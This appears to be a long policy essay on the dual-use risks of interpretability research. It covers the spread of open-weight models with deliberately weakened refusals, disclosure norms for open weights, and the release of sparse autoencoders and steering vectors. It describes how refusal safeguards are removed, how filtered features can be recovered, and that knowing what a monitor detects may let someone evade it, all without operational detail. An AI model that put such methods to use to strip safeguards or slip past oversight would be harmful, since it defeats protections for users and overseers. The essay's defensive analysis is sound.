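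This is only partly reassuring, because a refusal can hide knowledge the model already has, and someone who weakens the refusal doesn't need to add any. Bas and Novak also found that undesirable traits such as power seeking and flattery were among the easiest to steer. The experiment therefore supports Goodfire's view that the base model sets an upper limit on harm, but it can't show how high that limit is.

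Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a well-equipped attacker might, to estimate the worst-case risks. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that the resulting model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the company's "High" risk level in both areas. Compared with other open models, it might have added slightly to biological capabilities. The version of the study that appeared at a leading machine learning conference (Wallace et al., 2026) concluded that the "net new harm" from the release was limited.

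*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends this kind of testing for open-weight models in general, because users can change them after release. A developer that has tested for the worst case has already planned for the loss of the safeguards. A later paper that weakens them may then bring misuse sooner or to more people, but it shouldn't reveal a danger that the developer never considered. This argument is strong for models whose developers have done the testing, but it doesn't apply to others. It again depends on the baseline, because OpenAI based part of its conclusion on comparing gpt-oss with open models that were already available.

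Developers can reduce, as well as measure, the harm a model could enable once its refusals are weakened. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes evidence that filtering harmful topics out of a model's original training data prevents misuse more robustly. A model that never learned dangerous material has little of it to reveal when its refusals are weakened. But the report assesses the available protections for open-weight models as immature overall.

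### The case that it adds more

The best evidence about tools comes from 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of models with deliberately weakened safeguards. Between January 2024 and early March 2026, it found 3,471 such models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, along with 8,164 repackaged copies.

Making one of these modified models took a working knowledge of a model's internals until late 2025, when a free tool automated the job. People uploaded about 89 modified models a month in the 22 months before the tool's release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The number of people or groups who had produced at least one rose from about 640 to more than 1,055 after the release. Roughly 29 new producers appeared each month before the release and 92 each month after it.

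The tool automates a type of technique that 10a Labs associates with research by Arditi and colleagues, whose paper appeared about seventeen months earlier. This resembles the indirect path in the worked example, in which a paper adds a few capable people and makes a much more consequential tool more likely. But the tool may not have depended on that one paper, since other researchers were working on the same question and might have published something similar.

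The tool doesn't explain the whole increase either. It accounted for about 54% of new modified models in early 2026. If that share held for the whole period, people made about 155 models a month without it, well above the earlier 89. Some of those may have come from the tool, because 10a Labs could not link 38% of the original models to a particular tool. Either way, the automation seems to have had a large effect on supply.

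The tool's effect on use is less clear. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended modified models, and classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. But growth sped up in mid-2025, before the tool existed. 10a Labs connects it to easier ways of downloading and running models, which owe little to interpretability research.

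The counts also depend on a single AI model that sorted the search results, and no person checked its accuracy. Several repositories can hold the same model, and the survey didn't cover private sharing or other hosting sites. An earlier count, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), used a broader definition and found 11,598 modified models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face. The number of new ones rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025, and rapid growth had begun more than a year before Arditi and colleagues published. The models averaged 15,461 downloads each, but only about 8% had more than 10,000, and a single model accounted for some 20 million. Both studies found that the supply has grown quickly, though their estimates of its size differ.

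Each of these additions is more serious because release is irreversible. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one. It adds that one person who weakens a model can pass it to many users. 10a Labs found that other people had repackaged each modified model an average of 2.4 times, often in compressed form for ordinary computers. After one account with 936 copies disappeared from Hugging Face, its models remained available elsewhere.

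This fact supports both sides. If one skilled person can supply everyone else, the other 940 people in the example need neither the paper nor the tool, and a new technique for an old model adds almost nothing. For a new model, though, anything that makes the first successful modification faster or more certain affects every later user. The risk of a publication may therefore depend less on how many people it teaches than on whether its technique would work on the next model.

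The next models are also much more capable than those of 2024. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on its hacking tests as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's weights on July 27, 2026. AISI and CAISI tested it on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest US models, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so this shows a danger to small, poorly protected systems more than to well-defended ones.

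Goodfire's 2024 judgment therefore can't justify a release for these models. It assumed that the best open models were not capable enough to matter, which is no longer safe to assume, at least for hacking. This doesn't mean the judgment was wrong in 2024. It also concerned biology and persuasion, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking tests.

Tse and colleagues note that running and modifying the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the risk from them is concentrated among well-resourced groups. Consistent with this, 41% of the entries that 10a Labs found on Hugging Face had between three and eight billion parameters, small enough for a good laptop, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. For now, the models that people modify most often are far from the most dangerous ones. But *Guardrails Under Test* argues that size is only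 a logistical barrier, because one group with enough hardware could offer a modified model to the public as an online service. Such a service would make the most difference for research that applies to models of every size.

The *International AI Safety Report 2025* says that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. People therefore already misuse modified open models on a large scale, though this isn't evidence that interpretability research helped them. Stephen Casper, who took part in the 2023 debate about publishing, and three co-authors wrote the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* in October 2026. They report that leading developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern, and they examine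 mistakes by developers, distributors and governments. In the worked example, too, most of the harm from an ordinary paper's readers would be possible only because someone had released a dangerous model.

### Responsible disclosure without restricting the field

In a survey published in November 2026, Barez and colleagues list malicious use of interpretability techniques as a current risk. They compare the field with red-teaming, in which researchers attack a system to find its weaknesses, because both help attackers as well as defenders. They call responsible disclosure "essential" but do not think dual use justifies restricting the research, since better understanding of complex systems has often strengthened both attack and defense.

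They put much of the burden on developers, who should combine several independent safeguards and test them against attackers who are assumed to know exactly how the safeguards work.

Responsible disclosure is compatible with open research, since a field can stay open while its members hold back particular results. The survey doesn't give a threshold for when withholding is warranted, but marginal risk offers a way to set one. A finding about a small, old model with many modified copies in circulation would rarely warrant withholding. A technique that worked on new models of any size, published in a form that needed no skill to use, would be a much stronger candidate.

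The advice to developers is also easier to follow for hosted models. A company can add a separate monitor to a model it runs, but anyone who downloads the weights can leave the monitor out. Publication carries a different risk for hosted models, because someone who knows what a monitor detects may be able to avoid it without having the weights. The argument that the weights are already open doesn't apply to that risk.

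### What data would settle the dispute

Most of the available evidence concerns the supply of modified models or the abilities of unmodified ones. The number that matters most in the worked example, how many people a publication newly enables, is still a guess. Researchers could measure it fairly directly by recruiting people with different levels of skill and randomly giving some ordinary web access, others a paper as well, and a third group a finished tool. Each participant would try to change a harmless trained habit, such as a small model's refusal to discuss gardening. The share that succeeded in each group would replace the invented 60, 65 and 400, and nobody would have to produce a dangerous model. Harmless habits may be easier to change than real safeguards, so the differences between the groups would be more informative than the success rates.

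It would help researchers trace the indirect path from papers to tools if hosting sites recorded how each uploaded model had been modified. Researchers could then check whether the supply of modified models grows after a paper is published, after someone automates its technique, or only when distribution gets easier. The 10a Labs data come close, but the monthly averages hide any smaller changes that followed particular papers.

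Evidence about actual harm is the hardest to get. Tse and colleagues note that once people download an open-weight model, its developers can't see how it is used or trace abuse back to a source, whereas the provider of a hosted model can watch for misuse. Incident reports are the main substitute. According to *Guardrails Under Test*, Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI gave operational help. These cases involved at least 11 tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. For such reports to help settle this dispute, investigators would also need to record whether the model was open-weight, whether someone had modified it, and whether the unmodified version would have refused.

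*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) shows how to combine such evidence. It first estimates the risk of a scenario without AI, using historical rates, case studies, incident reports and expert review, and then estimates how much AI adds. It also tests how carefully a cybersecurity expert reviewed its figures, by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities the expert received. The same approach could compare misuse of an open model with and without a given publication, although the estimates would be rough until there were more incidents to learn from.

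Arditi and colleagues' justification would hold for papers like theirs if people who had read the paper did no better in the experiment than people with ordinary web access. It would not be enough for releasing a tool if people with the tool did much better and modified models kept appearing in incident reports.

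## Who should be told before publication when a model cannot be recalled?

Researchers whose findings could help people weaken a model's safeguards have to decide whether to warn anyone before publishing. In computer security, the usual practice is coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), which means telling the maker of the flawed system first. According to Aspen Digital, a technology policy program, CVD developed because reports of new flaws used to take companies by surprise, and many people regarded the researchers who found them as attackers. CVD gave companies time to make repairs and gave researchers a safer way to report flaws. But it depends on a repair reaching the people who use the system, which is hard to achieve once a model's weights are public.

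### The five steps of CVD

Suppose a researcher discovers that a specially made image lets a stranger take control of a phone through a photo app. Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, describe how CVD normally handles such a flaw. The process has roughly five steps:

1. The researcher sends a private report to the company that makes the app. For this to work, some company has to be responsible for the app and have a way to receive reports.
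2. The company confirms the flaw by reproducing it. Both sides have to agree that it is a flaw.
3. The company repairs the app, usually with a patch, a small change to the code. The flaw therefore needs a specific cause that someone can remove without ruining the app.
4. The researcher keeps quiet until an agreed date while the patch reaches people's phones. This helps only if users install the patch and nobody else finds the flaw first.
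5. The researcher, the company or both publish the flaw, with advice for anyone still at risk.

The delay matters because attackers often act faster than defenders. Lent and colleagues cite a report by the security company Rapid7, which found that attackers had used more than half of widely exploited flaws within a day of disclosure. If the maker has gone out of business, the researcher can turn to a computer emergency response team (CERT), which coordinates the response to security problems.

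CVD can work in much the same way for a hosted model. Lent and colleagues give the example of Nicholas Carlini and co-authors, who reported a vulnerability to OpenAI and published their paper in 2024, after the company had reduced the risk. If an interpretability researcher found that a company's monitor, which reads a model's activations, fails to detect a certain kind of request, the company could retrain the monitor and replace it for every user at once.

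CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, noted in an early brief on the subject that patches for machine-learning systems often fix only part of a flaw and can be expensive or make the system perform worse. It recommended that disclosures emphasize mitigations, which reduce the harm from a flaw, over patches.

### What changes when the weights are public

Suppose the researcher finds a simple way to weaken an open-weight model's refusals. The first two steps of CVD still mostly work, because the original developer is usually easy to identify and can reproduce the result on the same weights. But the developer may not agree that the result is a flaw. If it released the weights knowing that people could remove the safeguards, it might say that it had already accepted this risk.

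Repair is the larger problem, because the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot change the copies that people have already downloaded. Slow or partial rollouts are also a familiar problem in software security, but in the photo app example the phone's owner is the possible victim and so has a good reason to install the patch. Someone who wants to misuse an open-weight model has a good reason to keep the old version.

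There may also be no single party responsible for the model. One company may train it, while others fine-tune it, compress it, host it or build it into products. Lent and colleagues discuss a thought experiment in which researchers find an unrepairable flaw in a medical implant whose manufacturer no longer exists. The researchers must choose between patients' right to know and patients' peace of mind. An abandoned model raises a similar question, but most of its users can switch models much more easily than a patient can replace an implant.

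Finally, a finding may describe a mechanism that many models share, so there is no faulty line of code to change. Lent and colleagues describe a related case in which researchers found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset for training image models, and its maintainers took it offline. This did not change models already trained on it, so their developers had to choose between retraining them and accepting the risk. Disclosure at least let them make that choice knowingly.

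In June, the US standards agency NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that it says supports continuous monitoring and updating as the approach to AI security. A company can do this for a model it hosts, but not for copies on other people's computers.

### What early notice can still achieve

Early notice is probably most valuable for changing the next model. Before a developer releases new weights, it still controls every copy. If it learns of a weakness by then, it can test for it, change the training, filter dangerous material out of the training data, or offer the most capable version only as a hosted service. After release, it can do none of this for the copies already in circulation. So a researcher should ask when the next release is due before agreeing on a publication date, especially if the technique is likely to work on new models.

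Notice can also help companies that run open-weight models for their customers, since they can filter requests and answers. A business that has built the model into a product can add its own checks or switch models. Government testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute can measure how much harm the model could enable without its safeguards.

Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can put a warning on the model's page and prepare to look for uploads that use the new technique. This will probably reduce misuse only modestly, because 10a Labs found that modified models remained available elsewhere after one large collection disappeared from Hugging Face.

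Each additional recipient also makes a leak more likely. If each recipient had an independent 2% chance of leaking the finding, the risk of a leak would be about 10% with five recipients and 64% with fifty (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). A researcher can reduce the harm from a leak by giving the full details only to the developer and perhaps a trusted tester. Hosts need to know which models have the problem and what to watch for, but they can often prepare without knowing the exact technique.

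Nobody has settled who should be told before publication. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, asked in May what the disclosure period should look like when a flaw affects "every API consumer", meaning everyone who uses a model through its programming interface. It warned that the first cases were already setting the norms, mostly without involving the people who run disclosure programs.

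### How often do researchers say they gave notice?

Lent and colleagues checked whether researchers who study the security of language technology follow the norms of computer security. They searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language technology, for "security" together with terms for common attacks, such as "backdoor" and "inversion". They left out "attack" and "defense" to avoid influencing the results. They then checked the titles, reading the abstract when a title was unclear, and kept 80 peer-reviewed papers, 60 from 2019 to 2023 and 20 from 2024.

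The researchers coded each paper by hand. They first looked for CVD in the sections where authors would normally mention it, including the introduction, the ethics section and the footnotes. If they found nothing, they searched the full text for words such as "disclose", "contact" and "company".

None of the 80 papers reported coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Forty-one did not discuss ethics, and only 37% mentioned possible misuse. Lent and colleagues also classed 36% of the papers as functionally closed-source because their authors had shared no code or had given a link that was dead or led to an empty repository.

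Lent and colleagues' sample covers a good part of its field, since it included 70 of the about 200 security papers they found in a separate search of the main language technology conferences. But a paper that doesn't mention CVD doesn't prove that its authors told nobody, because they may have sent a private warning without reporting it.

For many of the papers, the researchers also had little to report. Some had studied small models they had trained themselves, so there was no outside developer to tell. Others had used older models such as Google's BERT, which is no longer state of the art. Lent and colleagues still consider BERT a candidate for coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) because many people use it. They found no clear statement about CVD even in papers on newer proprietary models.

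The survey is therefore good evidence that these authors did not think papers should report notice, but weaker evidence that they failed to give it when it would have helped. It also can't give a rate for interpretability research, because Lent and colleagues did not sample interpretability papers. A similar count of those papers would first have to exclude the many that expose no weakness, such as the one on formal and casual speech.

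Lent and colleagues recommend contacting the relevant parties 60 to 90 days before publication and saying so in the paper. For open-weight models, they recommend making a best effort to alert the developer or the platform that hosts the model. When the developer is small, a researcher can email the people who wrote the model's paper or post on its GitHub or Hugging Face page. Such posts are usually public, so a first message there should ask for a private contact and leave out the details.

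Lent and colleagues also want authors to explain their reasoning when they can't complete coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) or decide not to share code. They think missing code puts defenders at a disadvantage, because defenders have less time than attackers to rebuild it. That argument is weaker when the code is a finished tool for weakening safeguards, so authors who decide to give notice still have to decide what to release.

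Even best-effort notice takes work. Language researchers often test a method on as many models as they can, but Lent and colleagues point out that personal contact with developers doesn't scale as well. A paper on twenty models from ten developers could require ten conversations, each with its own questions and preferred date.

### How long is a delay worth keeping?

The recommended 60 to 90 days resembles practice in software, where the delay is becoming harder to maintain. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) describes coordinating reports for large open-source projects that keep a flaw private for at most 90 days. By April 2026, AI tools had helped people find so many flaws that the projects' processes were "bursting at the seams". In the same email discussion, Coopersmith (2026) quoted Stanley as being tempted to assume that any flaw found with AI tools is "trivially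 discoverable by others" and to give up on secrecy. Coopersmith added that other maintainers seemed to agree.

Repairs have also fallen behind discoveries. Fortune (2026) reported in April that, according to Anthropic, more than 99% of the flaws its Mythos model had found were still unpatched. According to Aspen Digital, maintainers had patched only 75 of them as of a May 22 update, and several had asked Anthropic to slow its reports. Maintainers can patch these flaws in ordinary software once they have the time, but more staff would not solve the problem for an open-weight model, because released copies cannot be recalled.

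A simple calculation shows why rediscovery matters. Suppose there is an even chance that someone else will find a result within H days, and that discovery is equally likely on each day. The chance that nobody else finds it during a delay of T days is then:

P = 0.5^(T/H)

Assume other people discover results at a constant rate. If there is a 50% chance that someone else finds the result within a year, a 90-day delay has about an 84% chance of ending before anyone does. If there is a 50% chance within 30 days, that falls to 12.5%. In the second case, a long delay mostly keeps the result from defenders, since an attacker who finds it has no reason to announce it.

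Nobody knows H for a typical interpretability result. It is probably short for a simple technique that works on popular public models, because several groups may be running similar experiments. A result that required an unusual dataset or a lot of computing power is likely to stay private for longer.

Delaying publication doesn't reduce the number of vulnerable copies of an open-weight model, as it can with software, so a delay is useful only while someone is preparing a defense. The publication date should therefore depend on what the people notified in advance have agreed to do. A developer's plan to test its next model within six weeks is a good reason to wait six weeks, but a request for more time alone is not.

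The choice of who hears first can also be unfair. Saini's *AI Openness* describes companies that now pool AI-discovered software flaws, fix them in private, and give the repaired software to paying subscribers or approved members before the public learns of the flaws. The justification is that attackers can turn a published patch into a working attack within hours. Saini warns that the security of open-source software will depend on subscriptions and memberships. If only the largest hosts of an open-weight model received advance notice, smaller hosts would likewise learn of the problem at the same time as attackers.

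Zorz (2026) reports in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* that OpenAI's five-stage plan for AI-discovered software flaws lets a project's maintainers decide who learns first. For an open-weight model, the closest equivalent to a maintainer is the developer. But the developer might prefer that nobody else find out, so a researcher shouldn't let it veto warnings to hosts.

### Sending one report to several companies

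Many researchers don't know where to send a report about an AI model. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, outsiders often have no way to tell a developer that they have got past its safeguards. Most existing channels require overly broad non-disclosure agreements, and developers grade the reports by criteria that outsiders can't see. An author who plans to publish should read such an agreement before sending anything, because it could prevent publication.

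Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarize a proposal by 34 authors to fix this. The first part is a standard report that identifies the system, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and names the policies the flaw violates. If the flaw concerns a model's outputs, the report should also include how often the bad output appears, which would help a developer tell a rare accident from a technique that works nearly every time.

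The second part is legal protection. A company's terms of service may forbid "reverse engineering", which could deter outsiders from looking for flaws. Longpre and Appel want companies to promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers without evidence that the researchers broke the company's testing rules. Lent and colleagues note that in the United States, good-faith security research is protected by the Justice Department's guidelines for prosecutors, not by a law. The legal risk is probably lower for work on open weights, since security researchers widely accept testing software on one's own machine.

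Longpre and Appel's third suggestion is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would receive reports and pass them to everyone who needs them. It would be most useful for flaws that transfer, meaning those that similar models often share. Today a researcher may tell only one developer and leave the others exposed.

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, built a system that does some of this. They first compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports, and forms had from 7 to 53 fields. The researchers found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors. Only two systems recorded whether the reporter had already published the flaw or was about to, although recipients of reports called this critical for deciding what to handle first.

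Anyone filing a FLARE-AI report first answers three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The system directs reporters who answer yes to the third question elsewhere, because even possessing such evidence may be illegal. Other reporters fill in six required fields and can add more detail. When a report names a model, the system suggests recipients such as the model's developer, security agencies and incident databases. The reporter can send the report to any of them immediately, or download it without sending it to anyone.

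This would save a lot of work for a researcher whose paper covers twenty models. But Longpre and colleagues have so far tested early versions only in sessions with security researchers, and have not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs. They also acknowledge that a central channel for unrepaired flaws could attract attackers. To reduce this risk, FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally.

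Longpre and colleagues have not yet extended the system to flaws that can pass from one open-weight model to the many models fine-tuned from it. They also consulted mostly North American and European organizations. The seven AI companies on their list don't include the Chinese developers of GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3, three of the most capable open-weight models.

### A comparison from cryptography

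Cryptography offers a recent example of disclosure without a patch. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government, consulted it on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

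The public still received a warning that told people what to do without revealing how to carry out an attack. According to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) announced on December 2 that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting systems now in use. The government urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that rely on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

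This works because a safer replacement exists and the owners of the systems want to switch to it. If a weakness is general to open-weight models, every replacement may share it, and people who intend misuse won't switch anyway. The example is more relevant to the hosts and businesses that use these models, who can act on a warning that leaves out the technique.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described new attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any production system. Interpretability researchers can also consider whether a weakness affects widely used models. If it does, it often calls for advance notice, which is rarely needed for a weakness in a small experimental model.

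*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) treats responsible disclosure as essential when a discovery threatens systems in use and people need time to prepare, but opposes slowing research. Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, argues that modern cryptography owes much of its strength to decades of open study and attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few AI companies. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field's growth.

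Her argument carries over to interpretability fairly well. Open-weight models let outsiders look for weaknesses a developer has missed or would rather not discuss, and a slowdown would lose this benefit without recalling any copies. But cryptographers can often replace a broken method with a stronger one, whereas interpretability researchers may find a weakness years before anyone knows how to build a model without it. Waiting for a repair could therefore delay publication indefinitely, so authors should set a publication date when they first give notice.

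## Which parts of a study should be released, and to whom?

After deciding whom to warn and when to publish, researchers have to decide what to include. They can decide separately about a study's finding, code, steering vectors and feature labels. AI companies, universities and benchmark organizations have made these decisions very differently, and their approaches are easiest to compare when applied to one example.

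Suppose a hypothetical university team studies an open-weight model with nine billion parameters that argues with its users about matters of taste. If a novelist asks it to put a comma back, it explains why the comma was wrong. The team builds a steering vector that makes the model more deferential. At moderate strength, the model restores the comma without comment. At high strength, it also agrees with a user who says that 7 × 8 is 54. The team then searches a public SAE for the same model and labels three features that are active when the model gives way to a user.

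A writing app could use the steering vector at low strength, and researchers could use it to study flattery. Someone could also use it to build a companion app that agrees with whatever its customers say. That would be bad for some customers, but a developer can already get much the same effect with a prompt, so releasing the vector adds little risk.

### Removing features before release

In January 2025, Goodfire let anyone download its SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* says the release was meant to speed up interpretability research. Goodfire first removed features it judged harmful. McGrath and colleagues report that about 30% of features were removed for the 8B model and 3.5% for the 70B model. Both figures include dead features, which almost never activate, so they don't show how many features were harmful or whether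 the smaller model had more of them. Most of the harmful features concerned graphic descriptions of crime, which the SAEs had picked up from their training data, LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots.

Removing a feature from the file prevents users from selecting it and turning it up, but doesn't change the model. On its hosted service, Goodfire also filtered what users typed and what the model wrote back.

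The filter disadvantages honest users, because a feature that can help a model produce something can also help people detect it. Google DeepMind illustrated its announcement of Gemma Scope 2 with a feature that seems to represent online scams and fraudulent emails. A company could use such a feature to flag fraud, but a filter for malicious behavior might remove it. Goodfire said it carefully evaluated safety researchers' requests for the removed features, but its policy lists no criteria, and a fraud-detection startup might not count as a safety researcher.

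Someone who holds the weights of a small model can probably undo much of this filtering. Goodfire had described its training method and named its dataset, so another team could train a new SAE and look for similar features. Training an SAE for a model of modest size now takes little compute. Kroonen AI's *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* (2026) reports about four hours on a single consumer graphics card, including collecting the activations. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* contains self-trained SAEs for all 64 layers of a model three times as large. For Llama 3.1 8B, training might not be necessary, since Neuronpedia displays another team's SAEs for the base model.

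These examples don't prove that the removed features would reappear. A quickly trained SAE may be poor, and Goodfire found that training data strongly affected which features were useful for steering. A useful SAE also needs more data as the model grows, according to Goodfire's *Interpretability Infra at Frontier Scale*. The company collected three billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, a far larger model, but it had built special infrastructure to do so. Filtering therefore probably delays people longer on the largest models. It does little against someone who wants to change only one behavior, because that person can build a steering vector without an SAE.

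Goodfire also left its feature labels out of the download and directed people who wanted them to its hosted service, which it retired in February 2026. By then, other people could make their own labels. Neuronpedia displays the same 70B SAE with labels written by an AI model, much as Goodfire had used Claude to write the originals. For example, Neuronpedia labels feature 44541 "technical identifiers and library names" and credits the label to a small version of Google's Gemini. Automatic labels can be wrong, so users lost some quality, but withholding the originals did not keep the features unlabeled for long.

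Only the first publisher of an SAE has a real chance to filter it. The university team took the three deference features from a public SAE that anyone can still download, so copying Goodfire's approach and publishing a version without those features would achieve nothing.

### Releasing the whole set

Google DeepMind made the opposite choice with Gemma Scope 2. It released SAEs for every layer of the base and chat versions of Gemma 3, in all five model sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It released them under the CC-BY-4.0 license, which lets anyone use, change and sell the material as long as they credit the source.

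The Gemma Scope 2 release came with advice but few limits. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, the page for one of the chat models, recommends particular SAE sizes and lists no forbidden uses. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* adds a recommendation for people who want to find features for steering. These usage guidelines cover what is likely to work but not what users should avoid.

Google DeepMind took some of the prompts for the chat versions from LMSYS-Chat-1M, the dataset to which Goodfire had traced its harmful features. The features may differ, because Google DeepMind had the Gemma models write new replies to those prompts, but the two companies faced a similar risk and made opposite decisions about it.

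An open release has no safeguards against misuse, but anyone can use it without asking for permission or explaining their work. This matters most for students, independent researchers and people in other fields. Google DeepMind also wanted outsiders to study how chat models refuse requests and how people get past those refusals, and a filter might have removed the features needed for that research.

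Google DeepMind's choice is easier to defend for Gemma 3 than it would be for a much more capable model. Anyone could already download and retrain Gemma 3, and its largest version is small by the standards of 2026. Training SAEs for the largest open models is still hard, so a free set for one of those would save someone planning misuse far more work. The deference vector is easy to make by comparison, so if the team uploaded it under the same license, it would save other people a few hours.

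### Sharing the code but not the vector

A third approach is to publish the method but withhold the output that others could most readily use. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) found that vectors meant to stop models from refusing harmless requests could also make the models easier to manipulate. They share the code and data needed to repeat the work, but not the "specific intervention parameters" that could weaken the safeguards of deployed models. They also report only average safety scores and leave out examples of harmful answers.

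Leaving out the harmful answers seems sensible, since such text can do harm by itself and few readers need it. The drawback is that an AI classifier graded the answers for harm, and readers can't check individual grades without rerunning the experiment.

The case for withholding the parameters is weaker. Goyal and Daumé learned each vector from 256 examples, on models of at most eight billion parameters. Anyone who can run their code can produce similar vectors without training an SAE, so the restriction mainly stops people who lack the skill or patience to run it.

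Suppose it takes three hours to remake the deference vector from the team's code, and that 200 people want it for ordinary purposes while five want it for flattering companion apps. Withholding the file would take up to 600 hours of the ordinary users' time. If two of the five gave up as a result, preventing their apps would hardly be worth 600 hours, especially since both developers could write a prompt instead. If those two had wanted a vector for something that could get someone killed, stopping them would easily be worth 600 hours. In either case, the protection ends once anyone posts the remade vector online.

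### Steering on someone else's server

The team could also let people try the vector without giving them the file. On Neuronpedia, visitors who sign in can steer with vectors they upload or with the site's own features. Neuronpedia allows 240 steering requests an hour, which is enough for an experiment but too few for a popular app. It also limits steering to models it has set up to run. Visitors can browse the features of Qwen-Scope, a set of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models. But according to Neuronpedia's *Qwen Scope*, the page for one of those models, they have to ask the staff to enable live use.

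These limits concern computing resources more than content. Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) bans illegal activity and abuse of other users, but has no rule about which behaviors people may steer a model toward. The terms add, "We're not sure how you could use Neuronpedia to do anything illegal". That was reasonable for the small models of January 2025, when Neuronpedia last updated the terms. Neuronpedia would need to reconsider it if the site let users steer models that can carry out serious hacking tasks.

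Unlike the publisher of a file, a host can ban a user, change its rules or switch off a vector. Neuronpedia also saves steering results, mainly to avoid repeating the computation, so it could in principle investigate a complaint. But a banned user could run an open-weight model elsewhere with the same public SAE, and Neuronpedia's own platform is open source. The user would mainly lose convenience, as Neuronpedia's *Introduction* presents the tools as needing "no setup and no GPU".

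For an open-weight model, hosting is therefore better seen as a way to include people who lack the hardware to run it. A demonstration with a slider for the deference vector would let a teacher show a class how the model goes from polite to submissive, which a paper can't do as well.

### What a license can do after a download

A license is permission to use something on stated conditions. If a user breaks a condition, the permission ends, and the owner can sue or demand that the user stop. The conditions on interpretability tools vary widely. Users of Gemma Scope 2 must give credit, while users of Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B must accept Meta's license for the model itself.

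Qwen-Scope has much stricter terms. They prohibit using interpretability tools to "interfere with model capabilities" outside scientific research. They also prohibit using the tools to create harmful content, such as violent or discriminatory material. Anyone who breaks these rules automatically loses authorization. Yet the same page promotes the SAEs for controlling a model's output and improving its training. If a company used a deference vector in a writing app, it would be changing a model's behavior for a commercial purpose, which the terms seem to forbid even though the page seems to encourage it. Qwen leaves the final interpretation to the project's owner. This uncertainty might deter careful companies without stopping people who intend harm, since they probably wouldn't read the terms.

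Every such license is hard to enforce, because people can use a downloaded file on their own machines, where the owner can't see them. The owner has to notice the misuse, find out who is responsible, show that the person used this particular file, and bring a case in a court with jurisdiction over them. If the chances of these four steps were 10%, 50%, 50% and 40%, the owner would succeed in 1% of cases (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4). The third step is especially hard for steering, because steered text usually carries no sign of which vector produced it. If the person trained a new SAE instead of using the licensed one, the owner may have no claim.

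A contract for a hosted service is easier to enforce. Under Goodfire's *Silico Terms of Use*, which cover its current platform, the company knows who its customers are and keeps records of their use. It can suspend anyone who breaks the agreement or whose use creates a security risk. When the contract ends, customers must delete or return Goodfire's materials and confirm the deletion in writing. Goodfire has to trust customers to delete the materials, but it can cut off their access itself.

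Licenses on downloads have some effect, because companies with lawyers tend to follow them and a hosting site is more likely to take down a copy that clearly breaks its license. Since they mostly influence people who want to comply, they should be short and clear enough to follow. For the deference vector, the team could use the same license as Gemma Scope 2 and add plain advice: the range of strengths it tested, the strength at which the model started agreeing with false statements, and a warning against using the vector in medical or financial products without further tests. That advice would help a careful developer more than a broad ban on interfering with the model.

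### Publishing results while restricting the details

Organizations that test models for weaknesses also have to decide what to release. The public needs to know how well the models did, but the test materials could help attackers.

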